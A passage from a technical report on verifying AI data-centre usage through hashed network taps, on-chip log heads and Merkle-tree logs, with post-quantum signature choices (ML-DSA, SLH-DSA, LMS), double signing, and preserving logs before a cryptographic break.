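Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for hashes at a data centre with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token travels in its own frame with about 200 bytes of content, so the data centre sends 200 million frames a second. Storing one SHA-256 hash per frame would take 200 petabytes a year. They call this a pessimistic upper bound, since real systems can put several tokens in a frame.

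Grouping more frames under each hash reduces the auditor's storage in proportion, but increases the amount of data the operator has to produce for each check:

| Frames per hash | Hashes per second | Hashes stored per year | Data behind one hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 200 petabytes | 200 bytes |
| 100 | 2 million | 2 petabytes | 20 kilobytes |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 20 terabytes | 2 megabytes |
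| 1 million | 200 | 200 gigabytes | 200 megabytes |

At 10,000 frames per hash, a year of hashes fits on one of the 28-terabyte drives that Cankaya and colleagues use for their cost estimate. Putting more frames in each hash does not reduce the operator's storage, because the operator has to keep the data itself. A year of outgoing traffic is about 1,260 petabytes and would fill 45,000 of these drives, costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre of that size.

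The auditor could store even less by building a Merkle tree from each minute's hashes and keeping only the root. At 20,000 hashes a second, each root would cover 1.2 million hashes, and a year of roots would take up 17 megabytes. To make a check, the auditor would pick a random position in the tree, and the operator would supply the hash at that position with an inclusion proof of at most 21 hashes.

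### Preventing the auditor from guessing the traffic

If a hash covers only one token in a standard message format, the auditor can find the token by hashing the format with each of the model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens and looking for a match. Unpredictable details in the message, such as an exact time, would prevent this, but future formats may leave them out.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens a hash must cover to stop an auditor from guessing them. They assume the auditor has a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, which compute 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5.2 × 10^20 a month. In that month, the chip could guess a sequence of nearly four tokens if every sequence were equally likely. Real text is more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the chip could guess about seven. They therefore recommend at least ten tokens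 per message, or one hash for every 100 frames.

The ten-token rule leaves less margin than it seems. An auditor with a copy of the model could try the most likely continuations first, and would often have far fewer than 1,000 options to consider for each token. Grover's algorithm also helps more here than against a full-length hash, because there are fewer possible inputs. Ten tokens with 1,000 options each give 10^30 combinations, which the algorithm would search in about 8 × 10^14 rounds. At one round per microsecond, one quantum computer would finish in 25 years, and 100 working in parallel would finish in two and a half years. Hashing 100 frames together is safer, and a log with 10,000 frames per hash already far exceeds that.

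### Signed roots from the taps

Cankaya's system overview builds on the same taps. For a data centre that answers customers' queries, it proposes monitoring units as small as a few hundred AI chips. Monitoring training would need a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links between its chips. The operator can add a manifest listing which hashes belong to which jobs. The auditor doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the secure facility can check its entries against the data.

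The overview leaves open where the auditor's recorder should be. A recorder beside the tap, in a room that both sides guard, would receive the hashes over a few metres of fibre that inspectors can see. Hashes sent to a recorder in another country would have to cross networks that the operator may control, and some could disappear on the way. Cankaya suggests placing a recorder in or near the data centre and, as a further precaution, having the taps sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges. A Merkle mountain range stores a growing log as a row of complete Merkle trees. For example, it divides seven hashes into trees of four, two and one, then hashes their three roots together into one.

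The signature lets the auditor detect dropped hashes. Suppose a tap produces 1.2 million hashes in a minute and the operator discards 100 of them before they reach the auditor. If the root is unsigned, the operator could replace it with one computed from the remaining hashes. If the tap signs the original root and the number of hashes, the auditor will notice that some are missing.

An operator that has recovered the tap's signing key through a quantum attack can remove hashes from the list and sign a root for the shortened version. This affects only new hashes, since the auditor already has the old ones. A recorder beside the tap would still receive every hash.

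A MAC could replace the signature if the tap and the auditor share a changing key. The auditor could then forge tags, but this matters less because the operator has its own copy of the hashes. The operator also needs to confirm that the tags contain no hidden information, which it can't do without the key. The auditor can reveal each day's tagging key the next day so that the operator can check them.

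### Disputes between the two copies

When the operator and the auditor hold different hashes for the same position, the lists don't show who changed theirs. The operator could have replaced a hash to hide undeclared traffic, or the auditor could have put 32 random bytes in its own list and then asked for the data behind them. The operator could not produce that data, and under Cankaya's rules an operator that cannot supply the data behind a hash fails the check outright.

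The two sides can prevent most of these disputes by comparing Merkle roots every evening and publishing each matching root in a newspaper under both their names. If the roots differ, they can search down the two trees and find the first disputed hash within minutes. Investigators are more likely to find the cause then than years later, because the operator still has the data and the equipment is still in place.

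A third recorder would help settle the remaining disputes. The light can be split again to give a neutral country the same hashes, and two matching copies would then be stronger evidence than one that differs. Cankaya proposes a similar arrangement for the secure facility, where the operator, the auditor and a third party each supply a computer and compare the results, but does not extend it to the recorders.

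Some mismatches will be accidents. Cankaya's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Auditors can't excuse every mismatch as a fault, because cheating would then be safe, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya calls for tests to measure how often harmless errors occur, and for an agreed series of increasingly thorough investigations, but the overview does not work out that procedure.

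### Guarding the fibre

The arrangement depends on secure fibre cabling. An operator that can cut into the line between the tap and the auditor's recorder can feed the recorder hashes of harmless traffic. It can also keep traffic out of the log by running a cable around the tap. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the building's perimeter and everyone who enters, along with random inspections of the optical parts.

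Those parts are easier to inspect than chips. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If examining a part would destroy it, the operator should be able to replace it without stopping the system, so that an inspector can take it to a laboratory with almost no notice. Cankaya lists as open questions how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how they can raise an alarm that a state could not suppress.

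Nobody appears to have demonstrated the complete device in hardware yet. Cankaya and colleagues call their April 2026 design conceptual. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. Cankaya's later overview still lists building the cross-checking taps and testing them against attackers as future work. The components are more mature. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, although it doesn't have to defend them against a state that owns the building.

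### Reading a chip's log head in person

An inspector can also collect log heads directly from the chips. Each chip would keep its latest chain value and record count in memory that only its logging system can write to, similar to the on-chip storage in Shavit's scheme or a TPM register. The inspector reads both values, 40 bytes in total, over a cable, then obtains the records from the operator and recomputes the chain. If the recomputed chain value and count match those on the chip, the operator has handed over exactly the records that the chip hashed.

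The cable has to lead directly to the chip, because an operator that controls the host machine could make its driver return a false value. The inspector also needs to know that the device is chip 42. A signed report would normally prove this, but after the break the inspector can instead send the chip a random number and ask for a MAC of that number and the log head, computed with a key the chip shares with the auditor. Without a shared key, the inspector has to rely on seals, physical marks or laboratory tests. Cankaya considers seals and built-in hardware identities useful additions but would not depend on them alone.

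Reading the log heads of all 10,000 chips would be slow, but a random sample is enough if the operator hands over a list of all the heads, 400 kilobytes in total, before it learns which chips the inspector will choose. Shavit's formula for sampling chips applies here, and is simpler because every chip has a head to read. By Cankaya's figures, if 300 randomly chosen chips all match the list, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the entries are false, which is fewer than 100 chips. At five minutes per chip, the readings would take 25 hours.

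Forged firmware can still replace any head that the inspector has not yet read, so the operator can rewrite the records made since a chip's head was last read. Most chips in a random sample will not have had their heads read recently. The auditor can reduce this weakness by keeping the full list of heads from every visit, since any later log must be consistent with it.

The operator also needs protection against an inspector writing down a false value. Cankaya suggests that an operator could insist on inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The operator's staff can also read the value from the same screen. A 32-byte hash is only 64 hexadecimal characters long, so both sides can print the readings, sign every page by hand and each keep a copy.

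## Signing log heads with post-quantum signatures

Shared keys and log heads read in person work only for auditors who arranged them in advance. A treaty partner that joins in 2035 would need to check a usage log with only a public key, so the log still needs signatures, and a quantum computer should not be able to forge them. Draft IETF guidance on fitting such signature schemes into small security modules covers four schemes. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on hashes.

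| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, for comparison | 32 | 64 | Run Shor's algorithm |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Solve a structured lattice problem |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | The same, at a larger size |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | The same, at a larger size |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Invert a 128-bit hash |
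| LMS or XMSS, a million signatures per key | Under 70 | About 2,800 | Invert a 256-bit hash |

The last row is for one common choice of settings. *Additional HSS/LMS Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2023) gives a range of about one to four kilobytes for signatures of this type.

### The lattice problem behind ML-DSA

An ML-DSA public key contains a list of numbers, t, which the signer computes from a public grid of numbers, A, and two secret lists of small numbers, s and e:

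```
t = A*s + e      (keeping only remainders after division by a fixed prime)
```

Without e, anyone could find s with school algebra. The small errors in e prevent this, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover s at the sizes in use. Leaving out some compression, signing works as follows:

1. The signer picks a random list y and computes w = A*y. It hashes the rounded value of w together with the message to get a small challenge, c.
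2. It computes z = y + c*s. If z falls in a range that would leak information about s, it starts again with a new y.
3. It sends c and z as the signature.

The auditor computes A*z − c*t, which equals w − c*e. Since c*e is small, this rounds to the same value as w, and hashing that rounded value with the message gives c again. The auditor also checks that z is small, because anyone could find a large z that fits.

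ML-DSA keeps its keys short by building A from polynomials with 256 coefficients each. ML-DSA-44 uses a 4 by 4 grid of these polynomials, and ML-DSA-87 uses an 8 by 7 grid. This structure makes the scheme practical, but attackers might be able to exploit it.

### How a hash-based signature works

LMS and XMSS build their signatures from short hash chains. To sign a log head, the signer hashes it and writes the result as 64 digits, each from 0 to 15, with a random secret for each digit. Suppose one digit is 6, and let H^6 mean hashing six times in a row:

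```
public value     = H^15(secret)       fixed in advance
signature        = H^6(secret)        revealed for the digit 6
auditor's check:   H^9(signature) = public value
```

A forger could turn the 6 into a 9 by hashing the revealed value three more times, but could not turn it into a 5 without finding an input that hashes to the revealed value. The signer therefore adds a three-digit checksum that goes down whenever the other digits go up, so any change to the message lowers at least one digit of the message or checksum. The 67 revealed values take up 2,144 bytes.

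One set of secrets can safely sign only one message, so the signer prepares many sets and puts the hashes of their public values in a Merkle tree. The tree's root becomes the long-term public key, and each signature includes an inclusion proof for the set it used. A tree with 20 levels holds 1,048,576 sets, enough to sign one log head a minute for almost two years. A tree with 25 levels would last about 64 years. The signer must never use a set twice, and restoring a signing machine from an old backup is a known hazard because it can make the machine reuse sets.

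An SLH-DSA signer does not need to keep track of which keys it has used. For each message, it picks a key at random from the bottom of a very large structure of trees. Each of these keys can safely sign a few messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. The structure has to be large because NIST required full security after 2^64 signatures. *Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) shows that a lower limit on the number of signatures allows each signature to be smaller.

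*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a NIST draft from April 2026, specifies six versions of SLH-DSA limited to 2^24 signatures per key. A log that signs one head a minute would take 32 years to reach that limit. A witness that cosigned heads for 100 such logs would reach it in under four months, so these smaller versions suit log keepers better than busy witnesses.

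With any of the three hash-based schemes, the security of the whole log can depend on hash functions alone. Kao's limit on the chance of forging a record adds the chance of forging a signature to the chance of finding a collision. If the signature is hash-based, the only mathematical weakness that can raise either chance is a flaw in the hash, which might undermine the Merkle tree anyway. Witnesses are still necessary because an operator that holds the log's key can sign two different versions of the log.

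SLH-DSA-128s uses hashes of only 128 bits internally. Hashes that short would be unsafe for storing log records, where a collision is enough for an attack, but an outsider needs a preimage to forge a signature. One quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need about 2^64 rounds to find a preimage, or 585,000 years at one round per microsecond. Finishing within a decade would take about four billion such machines. SLH-DSA also comes in larger versions for auditors who want more margin.

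### The cost in the running example

If each of the data centre's 1.44 million daily records carries an ML-DSA-44 signature, the signatures take up 3.5 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes a year. That is more than twice the size of the records, which are one kilobyte each. Ed25519 signatures would take up 92 megabytes a day.

Log heads are far fewer. At one head a minute, with a signature from the log keeper and cosignatures from five witnesses, the log gains 8,640 signatures a day:

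| Scheme on every log head | Signatures per day | Signatures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 0.6 MB | 0.2 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 21 MB | 7.6 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 40 MB | 15 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 68 MB | 25 GB |

Even a year of the largest signatures would fit on a cheap memory card, so designers can choose the scheme for log heads based on security alone. Signing is also fast enough. According to NIST slides, an SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 2.2 million hash computations, or about 0.2 seconds on an older 3.1 GHz server processor. One such core could cosign a head every minute for nearly 300 logs.

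A chip maker's signature on firmware can also be large, because all chips running the same version share one signature. A chip's certificates need only a few signatures over the chip's lifetime. Only the number of signatures made by the chips themselves grows with the number of records.

### What the chip must sign itself

The chip has to authenticate its own records, sign reports on its state and check the signature on its firmware, so it needs hardware that supports a post-quantum scheme.

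Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip designers can build into their processors. The industry group behind it, CHIPS Alliance (2025), names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists what each version supports:

| Version | Post-quantum signature support added |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | A command to check LMS signatures, and hardware to speed them up |
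| 2.0 | ML-DSA signatures on Caliptra's own firmware |
| 2.1 | An ML-DSA mode that signs a hash computed outside the accelerator |

None of these entries mentions SLH-DSA. The release notes describe the design, so an auditor would have to ask a chip maker which version, if any, a particular AI chip contains.

*Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit that handles ML-DSA in Caliptra. The circuit generates a key in 26 microseconds, signs in 61 and verifies in 31. Even if signing has to restart several times, it takes well under a millisecond, and a chip in the running example would sign once every ten minutes. According to a CHIPS Alliance specification, a version of the circuit that also handles post-quantum key exchange has an area of 0.11 square millimetres when made with a 5-nanometre process. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the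 area of a large AI chip, which is about 800 square millimetres.

A chip that signs usage logs must also protect its key from its owner, who can measure the chip's power use while it signs. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues added countermeasures and found none of the simplest kind of leakage in the critical parts of the circuit after up to a million measurements. At one signature every ten minutes, the owner would need 19 years to collect that many. But if the owner can request unlimited reports on the chip's state, and the chip signs 1,000 a second, collecting them takes only 17 minutes. The chip should therefore limit how often it signs.

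The TPM, the security component whose signed quote could serve as a log head, is also gaining support for post-quantum signatures. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* reports that version 1.85 of the TPM specification adds ML-DSA. wolfSSL's software can use ML-DSA with any TPM that implements that version, so older machines would keep signing quotes with classical algorithms.

### From Merkle Tree Certificates to batches of records

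Web browsers face a similar size problem. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the signatures needed to show that a website's certificate is genuine and publicly logged would take 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44, even in a short certificate chain. In October 2025 a Chrome engineer presented their design and said that simply switching to ML-DSA-44 would make the entries in certificate logs 8.3 times larger.

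Merkle Tree Certificates reverse the usual order. At present an authority signs each certificate and then submits it to a log. Under the new design:

1. The authority checks a website's request and adds an unsigned entry to its own log. The entry holds a hash of the site's public key in place of the key.
2. At intervals the authority signs the log's root. This one signature certifies every entry in the tree.
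3. Witnesses and mirrors check the log and add their cosignatures.
4. The website receives its entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the root.

According to the Chrome presentation, this makes post-quantum log entries about 100 times smaller. A slow signing device also no longer matters, because the authority signs once per batch.

The authority can also sign a subtree that covers only recent entries, which shortens the proofs. In the running example, a minute's 1,000 new records fit under at most two subtrees, so an inclusion proof needs about 10 hashes instead of up to 29. If one keeper and five witnesses each sign with ML-DSA-44, a treaty partner that has never seen the log would receive a record, 320 bytes of hashes and 14,520 bytes of signatures.

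A usage log's signed head already covers its records in the same way, so the log keeper never needs to sign each record. The chips' signatures are harder to combine. A certificate authority vouches for all its entries, but a data centre's records come from 10,000 chips, and the log keeper's signature cannot show which chip produced which record.

Each chip can instead put its 144 records for the day in a Merkle tree and sign the root, which reduces the daily total from 1.44 million signatures to 10,000. An inclusion proof in this tree adds at most eight hashes, or 256 bytes. The log should store the chip's signature as a separate record so that later heads cover it.

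| Who signs | How often | ML-DSA-44 signatures per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | Every record | 3.5 GB |
| Each chip | Every hour | 581 MB |
| Each chip | Once a day | 24 MB |
| One security module for every 100 chips | Every ten minutes | 35 MB |

With daily signatures, the auditor has to wait to learn whether the operator altered a record on its way to the log. An altered record will not match the root that the chip signs at midnight, but if the chip fails or loses power first, that root may never arrive. Hourly signatures shorten the wait, and a keyed tag on each record would let an auditor with the key check it immediately.

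In the last row, the chips use secret keys to authenticate their records to a nearby security module, which signs one root for all of them. This suits chips that cannot produce post-quantum signatures, but an operator that extracts one module's key can invent records for 100 chips.

### Confidence in lattices after November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found it. The attack exploits the polynomial structure that keeps ML-DSA's keys short.

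The result concerns how fast the work grows with n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial. The best earlier attacks do not use the structure and take exponential time, roughly 2^(cn) for some constant c. The new attack takes time of the form n^(log n) when the number of polynomials is fixed. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^256 to 2^512 for the earlier attacks, but only from 2^64 to 2^81 for the new one.

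These figures show rates of growth and leave out the real attack's constants, which are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, estimates that attacking ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group first used AI models to improve the attack, and made assumptions that favoured the attacker. By comparison, Babbush and colleagues' upper limit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve is about 2^26 of the resource-intensive gates.

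Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the new attack needs polynomials of extremely large degree. ML-DSA keeps the degree n at 256 and gains strength by using more polynomials, which makes the attack much slower. Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, but says that cryptographers should reassess its strength.

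Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's 3 December statement of confidence contains no technical details, so the case for ML-DSA rests more on CIRG's estimate of how hard it is to break. CIRG expects further improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make ML-DSA easier to break at its actual sizes.

There are also reasons for caution. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that work on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme, although HAWK relies on a different lattice problem and no production system used it. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now recommend ideal lattices, the most structured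 kind, as a foundation for security, though ML-DSA's lattices are somewhat less structured.

Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers have studied the post-quantum schemes far less than the older ones, which might leave the newer schemes more exposed to attacks found by AI. This concern applies most to ML-DSA and less to hash-based signatures, which depend on functions such as SHA-256 that researchers have been attacking for more than twenty years.

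An authority can replace ML-DSA for web connections once an attack becomes practical, but a usage log has to remain checkable for decades. A forger who broke ML-DSA in 2040 could backdate a log head to 2027. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For log heads that means ML-DSA-87, which adds only 19 megabytes a day at this data centre compared with ML-DSA-44. CIRG also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics.

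### Requiring both signatures

In double signing, the log keeper and every witness sign each head with two unrelated schemes. As with a single witness's two keys, this helps only if the auditor requires both signatures:

| Schemes that the forger can break | Auditor accepts either signature | Auditor requires both |
|---|---|---|
| None | Secure | Secure |
| One of the two | Forgeable | Secure |
| Both | Forgeable | Forgeable |

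Suppose, for illustration, that by 2040 there is an 80 per cent chance that someone can forge Ed25519 signatures and an independent 5 per cent chance that someone can forge ML-DSA signatures. If an auditor accepts either signature, there is an 81 per cent chance that someone can forge a log head the auditor would accept, compared with 5 per cent if the auditor relies on ML-DSA alone. Requiring both signatures reduces the chance to 4 per cent.

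Common software behaviour makes it easy to adopt the weak rule by accident. *tlog checkpoint*, the C2SP specification for plain-text log heads, requires clients to ignore signatures they do not recognise. This lets a log introduce a new key without disrupting older software, but an auditor's program that supports only Ed25519 will accept a head on its Ed25519 signature alone, so a forger could leave out the ML-DSA signature. The auditor's program therefore has to list both keys in advance and reject any head unless both signatures are present and valid.

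Both signatures should also cover the same data. The ML-DSA-44 signature does not cover a checkpoint's extra lines, so a forger who can break Ed25519 could change a date on those lines and sign again, and both signatures would still pass their checks.

The auditor also needs a secure way to obtain the log's public keys. If the auditor learns the log's ML-DSA key from a certificate with a classical signature, a forger who can break that signature can issue a new certificate for their own ML-DSA key. Cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) warns in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable anchors remain. An auditor could collect both public keys in person or check their hashes against a printed notice.

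### Choosing the pair

Most plans pair ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature, which protects against an early failure of ML-DSA only while the elliptic-curve signature remains secure. Valsorda concludes from the NSA's guidance of 2 December that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. In that guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for systems that use those curves, but still allows RSA and the larger P-384 curve as temporary measures. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would have needed a much better quantum computer and none has been reported.

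Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without a new attack. Schneier reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but adds that cryptographers call a scheme "broken" if it turns out to be weaker than expected. An ordinary forger might still be years away from breaking P-256.

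On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses the US government had announced. They did not name the affected schemes, but said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. SLH-DSA is one of those standards and can use SHA-256, so their statement is indirect evidence that SHA-256 still resists inversion. It is weaker evidence that SHA-256 resists collisions, because SLH-DSA depends on collision resistance much less than a usage log does. Outsiders cannot check either point because the companies are withholding their methods.

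ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are a better pair for a log that must last. No known quantum attack breaks either one, and a forger would need advances against both lattices and hashes. In the running example, signing every head and cosignature with ML-DSA-44 and SLH-DSA-128s would take 89 megabytes a day, or 32 gigabytes a year. Replacing ML-DSA-44 with ML-DSA-87 would raise that to 108 megabytes a day. A log keeper that signs for only one log could use LMS instead of SLH-DSA and save more than half of the hash-based signatures' space, if it can reliably track its one-time keys.

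Requiring both signatures reduces reliability. If a witness loses one of its two keys, its cosignature stops counting, and if a standards body withdraws one scheme, software might start rejecting every head. The auditor and operator should agree beforehand how to replace a scheme, and begin signing with the replacement before they stop requiring the old one.

### Deployment in transparency logs

Software for ML-DSA log heads exists. TrustFabric has added ML-DSA to Tessera, its software for building transparency logs, and runs staging witnesses that return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. Some logs that use Tessera now publish heads with ML-DSA signatures from both the log and these witnesses. A usage log could adopt this code, although it would still need production witnesses.

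TrustFabric plans to eventually phase out all signatures in Tessera except lattice-based ones. This would remove the classical schemes that are vulnerable to quantum attack, but logs would then rely on lattices alone unless someone added a hash-based option, which the C2SP specification would allow.

In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, Conner demonstrates double signing with a prototype for Sigstore, a free service that records signatures on software packages. The prototype signs each log head with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. It also signs a dated receipt for every entry with both algorithms, which increases an entry's size from about 1.7 to 6.4 kilobytes. Conner lists the choice of approach and the timetable as open questions, so Sigstore has not yet settled on this plan.

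The prototype leaves the certificates and the package signatures unchanged. Someone who can forge ECDSA signatures could still create a false certificate, but the log would contain evidence of it. A usage log with post-quantum signatures only on its heads would have the same weakness. The operator could not rewrite old records, but it could forge chip 42's classical signature on new ones, and the log would store them under a valid post-quantum signature.

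Conner also built two ways to protect the certificates. The first adds an ML-DSA key and signature to each certificate, and updated software requires both signatures to be valid. Older software ignores the additions and checks only ECDSA, so it remains vulnerable to quantum attack. Together with the double-signed log, this method increases an entry to about 19.3 kilobytes. The second uses Merkle Tree Certificates, which take only about 490 bytes of log space each in a batch of 295. But every client needs new software, and users may have to wait for a batch to fill.

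That delay matters less for a usage log, because its records arrive on a schedule and nobody needs an immediate answer. Its designers can also avoid the compatibility problems by allowing for large signatures from the start. Conner found limits on signature size throughout Sigstore's databases, message formats and web requests. Where the code could load any signature scheme by name, adding double signatures to the log required changing only ten lines.

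## Preserving and auditing logs signed before the break

Post-quantum signatures protect only the log heads that carry them. A data centre that starts using them in 2028 will still have older records whose heads, cosignatures and timestamps depend on classical signatures. Kao calls the danger "harvest-now, forge-later", in which an attacker copies the log today, waits for a quantum computer and then produces false versions. Hospitals, financial firms and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or more, so many of these logs will still be needed after their signatures stop being secure.

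An old signature is still useful as evidence if an auditor can show that it existed before anyone could forge it. Someone therefore has to commit to the log's contents before the break, using a method that does not depend on classical signatures.

### Preserving the log before the break

Suppose the 10,000-chip data centre logged its chips' activity throughout 2027 with Ed25519 signatures. By January 2028 the log holds 525.6 million records and 525,600 heads, each with five witness cosignatures. The auditor preserves it as follows:

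1. Collect every record with its chip signature, and every head, cosignature and timestamp, from the operator, the witnesses and other auditors.
2. Verify all the signatures and hashes now, and keep the public keys, certificates and revocation data used in the checks.
3. Look for conflicting heads and settle which version is correct.
4. Hash everything into a new Merkle tree with a strong hash function such as SHA-384.
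5. Fix the new root with post-quantum signatures, publication and copies held by opposed parties.
6. Repeat these steps for new records, and renew the protection of the old ones.

The collection has to be thorough, because a cosignature that first turns up in 2035 gets no protection from a root fixed in 2028.

Verification is quick. Kao estimates that one processor core checks 12,000 Ed25519 signatures a second, so it would need about four minutes for the 3.2 million signatures on the heads and 12 hours for the chips' signatures. A later auditor could repeat the calculations but could not query a revocation service that had since closed. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), the internet standard better known as RFC 4998, therefore requires archives to keep the certificates and revocation data needed to check each timestamp. An archive can also store a list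 of which algorithms were considered safe in which years. The standard's timestamps do not cover that list, so the auditor should add it to the new tree.

Conflicting heads are much easier to resolve before the break, while the log keeper cannot plausibly blame a forger. The auditor should ask each witness which root it stored and get the log keeper's explanation in writing. The auditor should also preserve both heads along with the findings, because discarding the rejected head would destroy the evidence of cheating.

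The new tree covers the original records and their signatures in log order, followed by the heads, cosignatures, timestamps, certificates and findings. Its root is 48 bytes. At one kilobyte each, the records total 526 gigabytes, which a hard drive can read in 44 minutes at 200 megabytes a second.

A post-quantum signature on the Merkle root of the old logs lets a newcomer check the root with only a public key, and a newspaper notice or Bitcoin timestamp shows that the root existed by a given date. The regulator and the treaty partner should each keep a copy of the root and the data beneath it, since they are unlikely to collude to change either.

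Until the data centre stops relying on classical signatures, every record made since the last fixed root is exposed. If the auditor fixes a root once a month and the break comes 25 days after the latest one, 36 million records have no protection. With a daily root, about 1.44 million would be exposed.

An auditor who fears that the break is close can hash the whole collection, publish the root the same day and verify the signatures later. Including false items does no harm, because the root shows only that each item existed by that date, not that it is genuine. The auditor can publish a second root covering the findings once they are ready.

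### Why signing again after the break is too late

*MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term storage, uses the same timing. Shortly before a signature stops being secure, the system creates a new attestation that covers it, so a verifier can tell signatures made before the key became insecure from those made later.

Suppose the break comes in 2031 and the operator of an unpreserved log does nothing until 2032. The operator then changes chip 42's record for one day in 2027 from "busy" to "idle", forges the Ed25519 signatures and signs the altered head with ML-DSA. An honest operator who also waited until 2032 could offer only the same kinds of evidence. The ML-DSA signature shows that the key's owner approved this version of the log, but not that the log looked like this in 2027.

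The operator could also backdate a head it signs in 2032 to 2028 without forging anything, since it owns the ML-DSA key. Signing late is still worthwhile if someone else independently dates the new head, because the operator then cannot make further changes unnoticed. But the auditor can trace the contents back only to 2032.

### Renewing timestamps and hashes

The archive's own signatures and hashes may also weaken. Gondrom and colleagues describe two kinds of renewal. Both start from a hash tree with a root signed by a timestamping authority.

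If the authority's signature scheme is about to fail, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one:

```
T1 = timestamp over the tree's root     2028, RSA
T2 = timestamp over H(T1)               2030, ML-DSA
T3 = timestamp over H(T2)               2040, SLH-DSA
```

In timestamp renewal, the archive covers an old timestamp with a new one without reading the records again. It can cover many old timestamps with a single new one by putting them in a Merkle tree.

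Suppose an auditor checks the chain in 2045, when forgers have been able to forge RSA signatures since 2031 and ML-DSA signatures since 2042. SLH-DSA is still secure, so T3 is genuine and T2 existed in 2040. Nobody could forge ML-DSA signatures then, so T2 is genuine too, and it shows that T1 existed in 2030. Nobody could forge RSA signatures then, so the root dates from 2028. If the archive had obtained T2 in 2033 instead, T1 might be a forgery, and the chain would prove only that the data existed in 2033.

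A weakening hash function requires hash-tree renewal. With N as the new hash function, the archive computes three values for each record:

```
h_i    = N(record_i)
e_i    = N(all earlier timestamps and proofs for record_i)
leaf_i = N(h_i, e_i)
```

The archive applies the new hash function N to the original records, builds a new tree from the resulting leaves, and has the root timestamped. It must use the original records rather than their SHA-256 hashes. If two versions of a record had the same SHA-256 hash, applying N to that hash would give the same result for both, and it would still be unclear which version was logged.

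A quantum attack on signatures requires only timestamp renewal, because the hash functions remain secure. But the standard requires every timestamp in a chain to use the same hash function for its tree, so an archive moving from SHA-256 to SHA-384 needs a hash-tree renewal even if SHA-256 is still secure.

The standard's tree cannot replace the log's own because it sorts hashes by value before combining them, which discards the order of the records. It also has no separate prefixes for records and inner nodes. An auditor can use it to show that a record existed, but not that it was number 15,840,001 in the log. The auditor should therefore also archive the log heads and use the log's own proofs to establish order.

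The Bouncy Castle cryptography library has functions that generate the requests needed for both renewals, as listed in its documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. The archive's staff still have to decide when to use them, because the standard by Gondrom and colleagues does not cover the monitoring of weak algorithms.

*ELSA* (2018) gives a timetable for storing health records from a doctor's office for 100 years. It renews signatures every two years, because certificates typically last that long, and commitments every ten. Over 30 years, a usage log on the same timetable would need about 15 signature renewals. *ELSA* also schedules a switch from RSA to XMSS by 2030. After the warnings of December 2026, a log's owner has good reason to switch sooner. According to Soghoian, NIST has said it will soon set earlier dates for retiring the older schemes.

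### Kao's migration patterns and case study

Kao compares three ways to move an existing log to post-quantum signatures:

| Pattern | Post-quantum signatures needed | Extra data for each record | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second signature to new records | One per new record | One signature | The existing system |
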